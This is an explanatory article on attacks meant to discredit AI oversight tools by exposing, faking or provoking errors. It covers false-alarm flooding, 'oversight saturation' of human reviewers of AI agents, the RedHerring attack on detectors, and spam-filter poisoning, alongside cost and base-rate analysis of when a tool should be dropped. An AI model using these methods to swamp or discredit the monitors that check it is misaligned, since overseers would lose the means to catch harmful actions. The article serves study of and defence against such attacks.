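# Attacks that discredit AI oversight tools

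## What a discrediting attack is

Every AI oversight tool depends on an institution that runs it and acts on its results. A discrediting attack is an attempt to make that institution distrust the tool and drop it, whether or not the tool still works. An oversight tool is any technical or institutional means of checking what an AI system does or where a piece of content came from. A misuse classifier, for example, is a model that flags harmful posts or requests. An agent monitor watches an AI agent's actions, and a watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that an AI generator leaves in its text or images. Audits, in which examiners inspect a system or the company behind it, are also oversight tools.

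A social media platform might use a classifier to catch hate speech. One adversary rewrites a hateful post, changing letters and words until the classifier lets it through. The platform's staff go on trusting the classifier. Another adversary writes hundreds of harmless posts, worded so that the classifier flags them. Moderators spend their week clearing the queue and answering complaints, and eventually the owner switches the classifier off. After that, any hateful post gets through, including undisguised ones from people who had no part in the attack.

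The adversary who slipped a post past the classifier practised subversion, which means getting past an oversight tool, or corrupting it, while it stays in use and trusted. The post was a miss (false negative), a harmful item that the tool lets through. The adversary with the harmless posts caused false alarms (false positives), harmless items that the tool flags as harmful, and used them for a discrediting attack. Misses can also be used to discredit a tool, for example when somebody gets a hateful post past the classifier and sends a screenshot to a newspaper. A discrediting attack only works if people hear about the tool's errors, whereas subversion works best when nobody notices it.

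### Three routes

An adversary can expose a flaw, fake one, or provoke an error.

An exposed flaw is a real weakness made public. Suppose someone finds that a misuse classifier catches a dangerous request in English but misses it in Zulu, and posts both transcripts. Everything in the post is true, and the damage to the tool's reputation may be deserved.

A faked flaw is a weakness that someone has made up or greatly exaggerated. For example, a campaign team might circulate a doctored screenshot of a watermark detector labelling a genuine press photograph as AI-made. Two related ideas are the liar's dividend and perception hacking. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence fake. Perception hacking means making people believe that a system has been manipulated, or that it has been manipulated more than it has.

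A provoked error is a mistake that an adversary causes the tool to make so that others will see it. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes one against a platform that runs two programs: a classifier that labels hate speech, and an attack detector that warns moderators when somebody seems to have doctored a text to fool the classifier. The adversary alters a post so that the detector raises a warning while the classifier goes on labelling the post correctly. A moderator who opens the warning finds hate speech, labelled as hate speech, and nothing to fix. The hoped-for result is that moderators stop believing the detector and that the company pays for a new one or gives up on attack detectors entirely. (The post in this case is hateful, and the warning is still a false alarm, because the detector's job is to find attacks on the classifier.)

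Provoked errors are hard to classify because the tool really did make them, but the adversary artificially raised their frequency. Suppose a classifier flags 200 posts a day and 180 of them are harmful, so 90 percent of its flags are correct. An adversary then adds 300 harmless posts a day that the classifier also flags. A moderator now sees 500 flags a day, of which only 180, or 36 percent, are correct. The classifier performs exactly as before on everybody else's posts, but a moderator who can't identify and exclude the adversary's posts will probably take 36 percent as a measure of how well the tool works.

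### From flaw to abandonment

For a discrediting attack to succeed, four things have to happen in order:

1. A flaw comes to light, because someone exposes it, fakes it or provokes it.
2. The people responsible for the tool believe that the flaw matters.
3. They trust the tool less.
4. They drop the tool or weaken it, for instance by raising the threshold at which it flags or by ignoring a whole class of its alarms.

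The attack can fail at any step. Moderators may recognise the 300 strange posts as a campaign and disregard them when judging the classifier. They may accept that the flaw is serious but trust the tool about as much as before, because they never thought it was perfect. They may also lose trust in the tool but keep using it because a regulator requires it or they have no alternative.

An adversary can also get an institution to drop a tool it still believes in, by triggering so many alarms that reviewing them takes too many resources. Strictly, this attack exhausts the institution and need not discredit the tool. In practice, the same flood of alarms does both, and outsiders often can't tell which effect led the institution to drop the tool.

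### The idea in computer security

Computer security researchers described most of this long before there were AI systems to oversee. They were usually writing about intrusion detection systems, software that monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in and alerts an administrator.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, studied Snort, a detection system that compares each packet of network data with signatures of known attacks. An attacker who knows the signatures can write packets that match them but carry out no attack. The researchers built a program that reproduced almost every signature in Snort's rule files, enough to trigger several hundred different alarms. They called the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo, and compared it to the boy who cried wolf.

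Two of the uses that Patton and colleagues listed are discrediting attacks, though they gave them other names. In an "evidence reputability attack", the intruder plants so many false alarms that nobody can rely on any evidence the system provides. In "target conditioning", which is narrower, the intruder repeats some innocuous activity until the administrator has investigated it, marked it as a false alarm and learned to ignore it, and then uses that same activity to break in. Snort is still running, but the administrator ignores the one alarm that could expose the break-in. Patton and colleagues tested the packets and the alarms, but only inferred how administrators would react.

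An adversary whose whole purpose is to discredit alarms appears soon afterwards in work on LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), a system libraries use to preserve electronic journals. Each library's computer holds its own copy and periodically polls a sample of the others to check that the copies match. If the result is ambiguous, the computer raises an alarm and a human has to investigate. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues, 2003) considers a "stealth" attacker, who wants to replace the journal's text without anyone noticing, and a "nuisance" attacker, who raises spurious alarms to make alarms less credible and waste the librarians' time.

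The voting rules show how different the two jobs are. In the simulated system a poll needs at least 10 valid votes. If no more than 3 voters agree with the computer that called the poll, it concludes that its own copy is damaged and fetches a repair. If no more than 3 disagree, it concludes that its copy is sound. Anything in between sets off the alarm. Let *M* be the number of votes the attacker controls and *L* the number of honest votes, and assume the polling computer holds a good copy. The stealth attacker needs

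*M* + *L* ≥ 10, *M* > *L* and *L* ≤ 3,

which means at least 7 votes. The nuisance attacker needs

*M* + *L* ≥ 10, *M* > 3 and *L* > 3,

and 4 votes will do. In this design, then, it takes fewer corrupted voters to make the alarm look foolish than to get past it.

Honest computers decide when to call a poll, so the attacker has to wait for invitations, and the simulations showed that a nuisance attacker must still spend significant effort over a long period. However, Maniatis and colleagues measured the nuisance attacker's success by the time until the first alarm. A single alarm would not discredit the system, and the simulation did not include librarians who might start ignoring alarms. LOCKSS relies on alarms to deter rational attackers, because operators respond by finding and removing the compromised machines. Maniatis and colleagues did recognize that this does not deter an attacker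 whose aim is to raise alarms.

Several of the same researchers turned this into a general scheme the following year. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, sorted attackers by what they want:

- **Stealth** damages the system by changing its state, and has to avoid detection until the damage is complete.
- **Nuisance** discredits the system by continually raising intrusion alarms.
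- **Attrition** stops the system from working for long enough to hurt the organisation that relies on it.
- **Thief** steals services or information.
- **Spy** watches who takes part and what they do.

Rosenthal and colleagues define the Nuisance adversary as one that does not intend to damage or stop the system. Its purpose may be to get administrators to switch off the alarms or ignore them, which makes it easier to carry out a different attack afterwards. Rosenthal and colleagues give no case of a Nuisance adversary at work, although they name real worms and viruses for Attrition and Thief.

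Attackers can also target a detector that uses machine learning by supplying some of its training data, so that it learns the wrong thing. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) divided attacks on such detectors by the kind of error they produce. An integrity attack causes misses, in which the detector classifies an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many misses and false alarms that the detector becomes effectively unusable. They wrote that if the attacker can influence the training data, an availability attack may force the administrator to disable the detector.

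In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) gave a later and fuller version of the scheme that tied availability attacks more closely to false alarms. In their example, an attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words to a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. The filter comes to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. Users who detect a failure like this "may lose confidence in the system and abandon it", but the risks can be even greater if users do not detect it. They therefore treated abandonment as a milder outcome than continued trust in a corrupted filter. They raised abandonment only as a possibility and did not study whether users actually left.

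Availability attacks differ from discrediting attacks, as an example from Barreno and colleagues shows. They imagine an unscrupulous merchant who gets a security filter to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop. This is an availability attack that uses false alarms, but the merchant needs the filter to stay on. If its owner loses faith in it and removes it, the competitor's customers come back. Integrity and availability describe an attack's effect on the tool's output, while discrediting concerns how the institution then responds. Either kind of error can discredit the tool.

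Current reference works differ on whether to include that next step. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an availability breakdown as interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. It defines an integrity violation as interference that makes the system perform badly and produce the predictions the adversary wants. Neither definition includes an operator's loss of trust. The false warnings in *RedHerring Attack* would seem to count as an integrity violation under NIST's definitions, since the adversary chooses the output, but Barreno and colleagues' later scheme would put them under availability.

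MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit keeps up to date. Its 2026.07 version lists eroding confidence in AI systems as a possible goal of an adversary. The entry *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes feeding a model inputs that degrade its performance, so that the organisation wastes time and money trying to fix it and doing its work by hand. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes flooding a system with data that triggers pointless detections. It also covers AI agents, where an adversary can bury human reviewers in trivial events and approval requests. MITRE rates the maturity of the first technique as "Realized" and the second as only "Feasible". These ratings apply to techniques, so they are little evidence of whether any organisation gave up a tool as a result.

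### Motive and effect

The four links do not require intent, although the word "attack" implies it. Patton and colleagues, for example, had honest motives and exposed a real flaw. They reported squealing to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software vulnerabilities, and to the US National Infrastructure Protection Center. They kept their own program private and proposed countermeasures. They also told readers that the technique undermines all the evidence a signature-based detector provides, and that it very likely works on many products besides Snort. A manager who read this and switched the detector off would have done what a Nuisance adversary hopes for, on the advice of people who wanted detectors to improve. That might even have been the right decision if the detector was bad enough.

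Hostile campaigns can fail at an early step. Patton and colleagues knew of a rival program called Stick, which could send 450 attack signatures from random addresses within two seconds. They considered it a poor way to feed an administrator false information, because anything so conspicuous looks like an attack, and they expected competent administrators to recognise it and soon build countermeasures. An administrator who recognises the attack has seen hundreds of false alarms but has no new reason to doubt Snort's ordinary alarms. Patton and colleagues worried more about a covert attack, which uses a few well-placed false alarms that nobody traces to an attacker.

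## Theory: when a visible failure is a reason to drop a tool

Every oversight tool makes mistakes, so one mistake, however embarrassing, isn't enough to decide whether an institution should drop the tool. The institution has to ask whether it would be better off with a different tool, or with none. A discrediting attack can lead it to the wrong answer, but some attacks do enough damage that it should drop the tool.

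### Costs on each side

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, treated the choice as a matter of expected cost. An administrator can respond to a false alarm or fail to respond to a real intrusion. Let *C* be the cost of failing to respond divided by the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that a given event is an intrusion. Let *d* be the probability that the detector flags an intrusion, and *a* the probability that it flags a harmless event. Responding to alarms is worthwhile when

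*C* × *d* × *p* > *a* × (1 − *p*).

The left side is the expected loss from ignoring the real alarms, and the right side is the cost of chasing the false ones. Ignoring every alarm is equivalent to having no detector, so the inequality also shows whether the detector is worth running. Ulvila and Gaffney choose between two detectors by calculating the difference in their expected costs. They object to judging detectors by a fixed ceiling on false alarms, because the right ceiling depends on how common intrusions are and how much a missed one costs.

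Their formula leaves out misplaced confidence. Suppose an institution's staff did daily spot checks that caught two harmful actions a day, and stopped when the institution bought a monitor. The monitor's benefit is then only the harm it prevents beyond those two actions a day. The institution should therefore keep a tool as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the losses from false alarms and misplaced confidence, and does so by a wider margin than the best available replacement would.

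### Rare harms make a good monitor look bad

Suppose an agent monitor checks 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms, so 9 of its 109 alarms, or about 8 percent, are real. If an adversary then provokes 400 more false alarms a day, only 9 in 509 are real, which is under 2 percent, but the monitor still catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions.

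Even during the attack, the monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and about 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A manager who hears that 98 percent of the alarms are false may still conclude that the monitor can't tell the two apart. That conclusion is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test without considering how rare the thing it tests for is.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), did this arithmetic for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness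 depends more on how rarely it raises false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions.

Whether 2 percent is too low depends on how much worse a missed harmful action is than a false alarm. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm. The table compares the monitor with no monitor, and with a hypothetical replacement that catches fewer harmful actions but that the adversary can't provoke.

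| Option | Harmful actions missed per day | False alarms per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Monitor, before the attack | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Monitor, during the attack | 1 | 500 | 600 |
| Replacement | 3 | 20 | 320 |

The attack triples the cost of running the monitor, but switching it off would cost the institution another 400 a day. Moving to the replacement would be sensible while the attack lasts but a mistake once it stops. The institution would also need reason to believe the replacement resists such attacks, since it may have shown no failures only because nobody has attacked it yet.

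By Ulvila and Gaffney's inequality, the monitor is worth running before the attack if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and during the attack if it is more than about 56 times as bad. An institution whose ratio lies between 11 and 56 would therefore be right to stop using the monitor during the attack, but one with a higher ratio would help the adversary by stopping.

Few institutions know their ratio, but they can estimate it with a simple method from medicine. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, ask how likely an illness must be before a patient would accept further investigation. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an official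 who would investigate an alarm only if it had at least a 1 percent chance of being real treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For that official, the monitor's alarms are worth investigating both before and during the attack.

Axelsson also assumed, with less evidence, that a security officer would tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one. He acknowledged that nobody had run an experiment on this in computer security, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies seemed to show that most people would have lost all faith in a device once half its alarms were false. If so, people would ignore the monitor in the example from its first day, even without an adversary.

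*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) provides a partial test. Fifty-one volunteers played junior security analysts and decided which of 50 suspicious-login alarms to escalate to a senior colleague. For one group, 50 percent of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86 percent were. The median volunteer escalated 83 percent of the real alarms in the first group and 86 percent in the second, which was not a significant difference. The second group took about 40 percent longer.

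The alarms that the second group passed on were also much less likely to be real (a median of 33 percent, against 80 percent), but most of that gap is again due to the base rate. If the second group had passed on real and false alarms at the same rates as the first, only about 39 percent of the alarms it passed on would have been real, because it saw so few real ones. The volunteers worked for less than an hour and couldn't switch the detector off, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms an institution will tolerate before it abandons a tool.

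### When reviewers run out of time

The table assumes that somebody examines every alarm. Suppose instead that the staff can examine only 150 a day. Before the attack, they get through all 109. During it, they face 509, and if they pick 150 at random, they will find on average two or three of the nine real ones. The daily cost rises to about 880, barely less than the cost of having no monitor. A manager who complains that the monitor isn't helping is nearly right, even though it works as well as it did before the attack. More reviewers, or a better way to sort the alarms, would restore most of its value.

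Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, call this an "oversight saturation attack" and rate its likelihood as high and its impact as severe. They based their framework mainly on published work, theoretical analysis and expert consultation, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing against live systems. The attack closely resembles the flooding with trivial events and approval requests in MITRE's catalogue.

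Large platforms have little spare capacity to review false alarms, even without an attacker. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) considers software that scans people's phones for illegal material. Messaging services carry billions of messages a day, so a false alarm on one in a thousand would leave people with millions to review each day. An attacker could add to these by circulating harmless images altered to match the scanner's list.

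Burglars have long exploited the same limit. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Locks and Alarms* describes a thief who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides in the bushes while the guards search and find nothing. Half an hour later he sets it off again, the guards stay indoors, and he walks in. Many police forces have a rule that after a certain number of false alarms from one address, typically three to five in a year, they send no car until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. The rule saves police time, but it counts false alarms no matter who caused them, so a burglar can set off enough of them to delay the police response to a real break-in.

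An institution can also keep using alarms but respond to them more slowly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" in response to the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. When harm happens quickly, though, a delayed response may come too late to prevent it.

### A failure that somebody went looking for

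The base-rate example concerns a stream of alarms, but an institution often has to react to a single published failure. What it should conclude depends on how the failure became known.

Suppose an institution is 80 percent confident that a tool is sound, and take two illustrative cases. In one, an ordinary user stumbles on a failure. The chance of this happening is 0.05 if the tool is sound and 0.5 if it is unsound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is sound is now

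(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.29.

In the other case, a determined searcher finds the failure. Such a person would succeed with probability 0.9 against a sound tool and 1.0 against an unsound one, so the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0) = 0.78.

The two screenshots might be identical, so an adversary does best to hide the search and present the failure as one that anybody might have run into. An institution that believes the adversary will lower its confidence that the tool is sound to 0.29, when it should have stayed at 0.78. If the institution drops tools it thinks are probably unsound, it will drop this one.

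These probabilities depend on how many items each person tried. Suppose a sound tool gets 1 item in 1,000 wrong, an unsound one gets 14 in 1,000 wrong, and errors are independent. Somebody who tries 50 items has about a 5 percent chance of seeing an error from the sound tool and a 50 percent chance of seeing one from the unsound tool. With 2,300 items, the chance is 90 percent for the sound tool, and an error from the unsound tool is practically certain. On average, the sound tool would make two or three errors in those 2,300 attempts, and the unsound tool about 32. If the searcher found exactly one error, the full record would be overwhelming evidence that the tool is sound, but the adversary publishes the error and leaves out the 2,299 correct results.

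Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the general problem with a "clever arguer" hired to argue that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave out inconvenient ones. In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky suggests that a listener should grow more confident as the arguer adds points, and much less confident when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows that there are no more. By that reasoning, a critic who had a year, a budget and a motive but presents only one screenshot has provided some evidence in the tool's favour, unless the critic is holding back other failures.

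*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what happens when policy makers don't make this allowance. In its simulations, a community of scientists tests two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and shares the results. Policy makers start out sceptical of the better treatment and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that favour the worse treatment. Under many settings, the scientists correctly concluded which treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool.

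Weatherall and colleagues argue that fraud is riskier for a propagandist than selectively sharing real results, and often less effective. Someone trying to discredit an oversight tool may likewise do better by collecting the tool's real errors than by faking them. However, the policy makers in their simulations take every result at face value, and count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. No one has tested whether the people who run AI oversight tools are as trusting.

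Even a modest suspicion that someone is searching for failures helps a good deal. Suppose that, before any failure appears, the institution thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a determined searcher is at work, whether or not the tool is sound. After a failure of unknown origin, the institution's confidence in the tool should fall only to about 0.59, because searchers produce so many of the failures that people see. An operator can just as easily make the opposite mistake by dismissing every critic as hostile. That operator's confidence will stay at 0.78 after accidental failures that should have lowered it to 0.29.

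### When a searched-for failure should still end a tool

Some tools are claimed to withstand a determined search for failures. If the designers of a watermark say that nobody can forge it without the secret key, a successful forgery is strong evidence against that claim, however long it took. If the chance of a successful forgery is 0.01 when the claim is true and 1.0 when it is false, a forgery lowers confidence in the claim from 0.8 to 0.04. A monitor meant to stop skilled attackers should be held to a similar standard, because those attackers will search for failures too.

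Publishing an attack can also ruin a sound tool. Suppose the searcher posts a recipe for getting past the monitor in the table, and the monitor afterwards catches 2 harmful actions in 10 instead of 9. With 100 false alarms a day, its daily cost rises to 900, against 320 for the replacement. The institution should switch, even if it is sure that the monitor worked well last week and that the searcher meant harm. If the operator can repair the flaw quickly, the calculation changes again.

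The effort needed to find a failure also matters. A failure that takes a specialist months to find is weak evidence about everyday use, but one that a newcomer finds in ten attempts is close to an accidental discovery, whatever the newcomer's motives.

### False bad ratings

Institutions also hear about flaws second-hand, and some of those reports are lies. Computer scientists have studied this problem in reputation systems, where members of a network rate each other and use the ratings to decide whom to deal with. In a bad-mouthing attack, malicious members give falsely low ratings to members who behave well. Faking a flaw in an oversight tool is much the same kind of attack.

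According to *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014), a single bad-mouther has so little effect that a system can ignore it, but a colluding group can lower a good member's score. The paper proposes giving second-hand ratings less weight than direct experience. For an oversight tool, that would mean giving the institution's own test results more weight than outside complaints. This defence works less well against provoked errors, because they appear in the institution's own logs.

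Attackers can also space out their attacks. *DGTEN* (2025), which presents a model for predicting trust between members of a network, simulates an attack that hits 10 percent of the well-behaved members in one period and pauses in the next. Reputations partly recover during the pauses, so the pattern resembles natural fluctuation even as trust declines over the long run.

Punishing false accusers can discourage honest ones. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) explains that reputation systems can't observe the truth directly, so they judge an accusation by how well it fits what other members believe. The first honest witness to a real fault will therefore look like a liar, and penalties will discourage the next one. An institution that threatens people who report flaws runs the same risk.

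*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) analyses a scheme in which clients lose money when they submit a negative report. In that model, each malicious client can get at most one false report recorded, if clients can't easily change identity. Honest clients also lose money when they submit a negative report, which makes it harder for them to establish a reputation for honesty.

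A large enough campaign can discredit the ratings themselves. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) warns that a flood of dishonest recommendations, good or bad, will drive users away or stop them from relying on recommendations at all. All this work concerns ratings within computer networks, and applying it to the reputation of AI oversight tools is an analogy that still needs testing.

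### Who gets the blame

An institution can do all these calculations correctly and still drop a good tool, because the official who decides may be trying to avoid blame. If a harmful action gets past a monitor that newspapers have called broken, people ask why the official kept it. The same action may look like bad luck if there was no monitor.

In the running example, the monitor reduces misses from ten a day to one. An official who cares only about blame will switch it off if a miss by the discredited monitor brings more than ten times as much blame as a miss with no monitor. The adversary only needs the official to expect that other people will believe the story, even if the official still trusts the monitor and doesn't think the flaw matters.

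Fear of blame can also lead officials to keep a tool they should drop. If a disaster follows the removal of a safeguard, the person who removed it is easy to identify, so a cautious official may keep a useless monitor running for years. One volunteer in the intrusion-alarm experiment reported a similar caution, passing on many doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed. No one has tested whether the pressure to keep a tool or the pressure to drop it is stronger for the people who run AI oversight tools. The answer probably depends on whether the tool's errors or its removal would attract more attention.

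## Laboratory attacks that provoke false alarms

Computer scientists have built several attacks that make a detector raise false alarms, and have measured how often they succeed. Most were studying denial of service, which means stopping people from using a system. RedHerring is unusual because its stated purpose is to make moderators distrust the detector. Together, the experiments show that an adversary with few resources can provoke errors in the laboratory, but they provide much less evidence about how the people who run the tools would respond.

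### Spam that spoils the filter

A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail can learn to block legitimate messages, as Barreno and colleagues warned in 2010. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already made this happen in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), where they attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive, and that the attacker can send mail to the organisation and choose the words in the body. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns from them.

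SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Let *S* and *H* be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and let *s* and *h* be the numbers of each that contain the word. The raw score is

*P* = (*H* × *s*) / (*H* × *s* + *S* × *h*).

A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. A rare word is weak evidence either way, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a default value *x*:

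*f* = (*k* × *x* + *n* × *P*) / (*k* + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* sets how much weight the default gets. SpamBayes then combines the scores of up to 150 words, those furthest from 0.5, into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

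Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.09, so the filter treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.68, and the filter treats it as evidence of spam in any message that uses it. An attack message can contain tens of thousands of different words, so the attack raises the scores of much of the language at once.

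Nelson and colleagues ran this "dictionary attack" on a public collection of email, using training sets of 10,000 messages. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The researchers called the filter unusable at that point.

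The attack was more conspicuous than the figure of 1 percent suggests. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, so an administrator who checked message sizes might have noticed it. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid such checks but did not pursue this.

The researchers tested two defences. One, called Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much damage a new message would do to the filter before adding it to the training data. They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages with and without the new one, counted the errors on 50 others, and repeated this with five different samples. On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple cutoff therefore caught every attack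 message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

That defence failed against a "focused" attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one future message, such as a competitor's bid, and trains the filter to block it. These attack messages have little effect on how the filter sorts the mail the organisation already has, so the test doesn't catch them. But the focused attack is a form of subversion, because the attacker needs the victim to keep using the filter.

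The other defence recalculates the cutoffs for "legitimate" and "spam" after each round of training, on the assumption that the attack raises every message's score by a similar amount. With this defence, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all the real spam in the "unsure" category, even when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the training set.

Nelson and colleagues wrote that enough false alarms would force a victim to disable the filter, or at least to search the spam folder often for lost messages. Only the first outcome would satisfy an adversary who wants the filter gone. The researchers assumed that users would do one or the other, but their experiment included no users.

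In 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described a similar attack on automatic defences against computer worms. Nelson and colleagues explain that the attacker's machine first behaves suspiciously enough for a program called Autograph to start learning from its traffic. The machine then sends traffic that resembles normal use, and Autograph produces rules that block legitimate users. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack" because the defence reacts to something harmless. In 2007 they argued that checking new rules against a sample of normal traffic would not reliably prevent it.

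### RedHerring

*RedHerring Attack*, by the computer scientist Jonathan Rusert, targets detectors that look for texts altered to fool a classifier. The attack changes a text so that it meets three conditions:

1. The detector flags the text as an attack.
2. The classifier still labels the text correctly.
3. People think the text means the same as it did before.

If the classifier got the label wrong, the detector's warning would be justified. If the meaning changed, a moderator might blame the classifier or conclude that the warning was reasonable. The third condition also discourages odd spellings, which would make a moderator suspect tampering.

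Rusert illustrates the motive with a spammer whose altered messages no longer get past the detector. The spammer starts sending harmless messages that trigger the detector, and moderators review and approve them. If this happens often enough, the company may drop the detector, and the spammer can go back to sending altered spam. This scenario is more convincing than the one about hate speech, because on Rusert's imagined platform the detector double-checks posts that the classifier has let through. If the classifier recognised a hateful post, the platform could reject it before the detector or a moderator saw it.

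The attack program looks for the words that matter most to the classifier and uses a language model to suggest extra words that would fit beside them. It keeps a word that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. One added word is often enough. In a review of the film *Stuart Little 2*, a detector raised a false alarm after the program changed "without stickiness" to "without any stickiness".

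Rusert tested RedHerring on three detectors, all of which measure how the classifier responds to small changes in a text. WDR removes words one at a time and records how the classifier's output shifts. FGWS swaps rare words for common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier becomes much less confident. UAPAD adds a standard disturbance to the text and raises an alarm if the label changes.

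The table shows how many percentage points each detector's accuracy fell, averaged over three classifiers. Nobody had altered these texts to fool the classifier, so every alarm was false, and each point of lost accuracy means one more false alarm per hundred texts.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories (AG News) | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
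| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |

In one of the worst cases, FGWS correctly raised no alarm on 92 percent of IMDB reviews before the attack, but on only 22 percent after it. Short texts were generally easier to attack, probably because one extra word changes a 20-word review much more than a 200-word one. The classifiers became slightly more accurate under attack, by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack program rejected any word that would have made them fail. A moderator comparing the classifier with the detector would therefore see a good classifier and a detector that often raised false alarms.

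Some of the detectors were inaccurate even before they were attacked. On untouched Rotten Tomatoes reviews, WDR was right only 55 percent of the time when it worked with one of the classifiers, so it flagged almost half of all ordinary reviews. Few companies would pay moderators to check the output of such a detector, even without an adversary. The attacks on detectors that started above 80 or 90 percent accuracy are better evidence that RedHerring could ruin a tool somebody might use.

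The attacking program in these experiments could also submit texts to both the classifier and the detector without limit, and it usually received each one's confidence score. A platform that doesn't reveal whether its detector has flagged a post would be harder to attack. Rusert cites hate speech and spam as the motivation for the attack but tested it on news stories and film reviews, so it is unclear how well it works on the content that moderators handle.

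### What the annotators judged

Rusert also paid three people to review 120 texts: 40 altered by RedHerring, 40 altered by PWWS and 40 unaltered. PWWS is an ordinary attack that swaps words for synonyms to fool the classifier. For each text, the reviewers saw the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, then decided whether an attacker had modified the text to trick the classifier. They agreed with the detector on 41 percent of the RedHerring texts, 67 percent of the PWWS texts and 87 percent of the unaltered ones.

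This shows that people often disagreed with the detector's verdicts on RedHerring texts. Rusert takes it as evidence that RedHerring causes distrust of the detector, but the annotators judged texts, and Rusert didn't ask whether they trusted the detector or would keep using it. People can reject several of a detector's verdicts and still want its verdict on the next text. To measure lost trust, the study could have checked whether the annotators became less willing to believe correct warnings after seeing a run of false ones.

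The instructions may also have encouraged the annotators to disagree with the detector by telling them twice that it could make mistakes. A moderator might start out with more trust in a tool their company had bought. There were only three annotators, and their agreement with one another was no more than fair (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

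There is also some doubt about whether the detector's warnings were mistakes, as the instructions counted them. An adversary had tampered with every RedHerring text, although not to trick the classifier. Security staff might want to know about anyone who edits posts by machine to set off their platform's alarms. If they treated the flagged posts as traces of a campaign, the attack would have exposed the adversary.

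### Letting the classifier overrule the detector

Rusert's proposed defence, the "confidence check", cancels the detector's alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a chosen threshold. An ordinary attack usually lowers that confidence, even when it succeeds, but RedHerring is designed not to disturb the classifier. The defence works without retraining either program.

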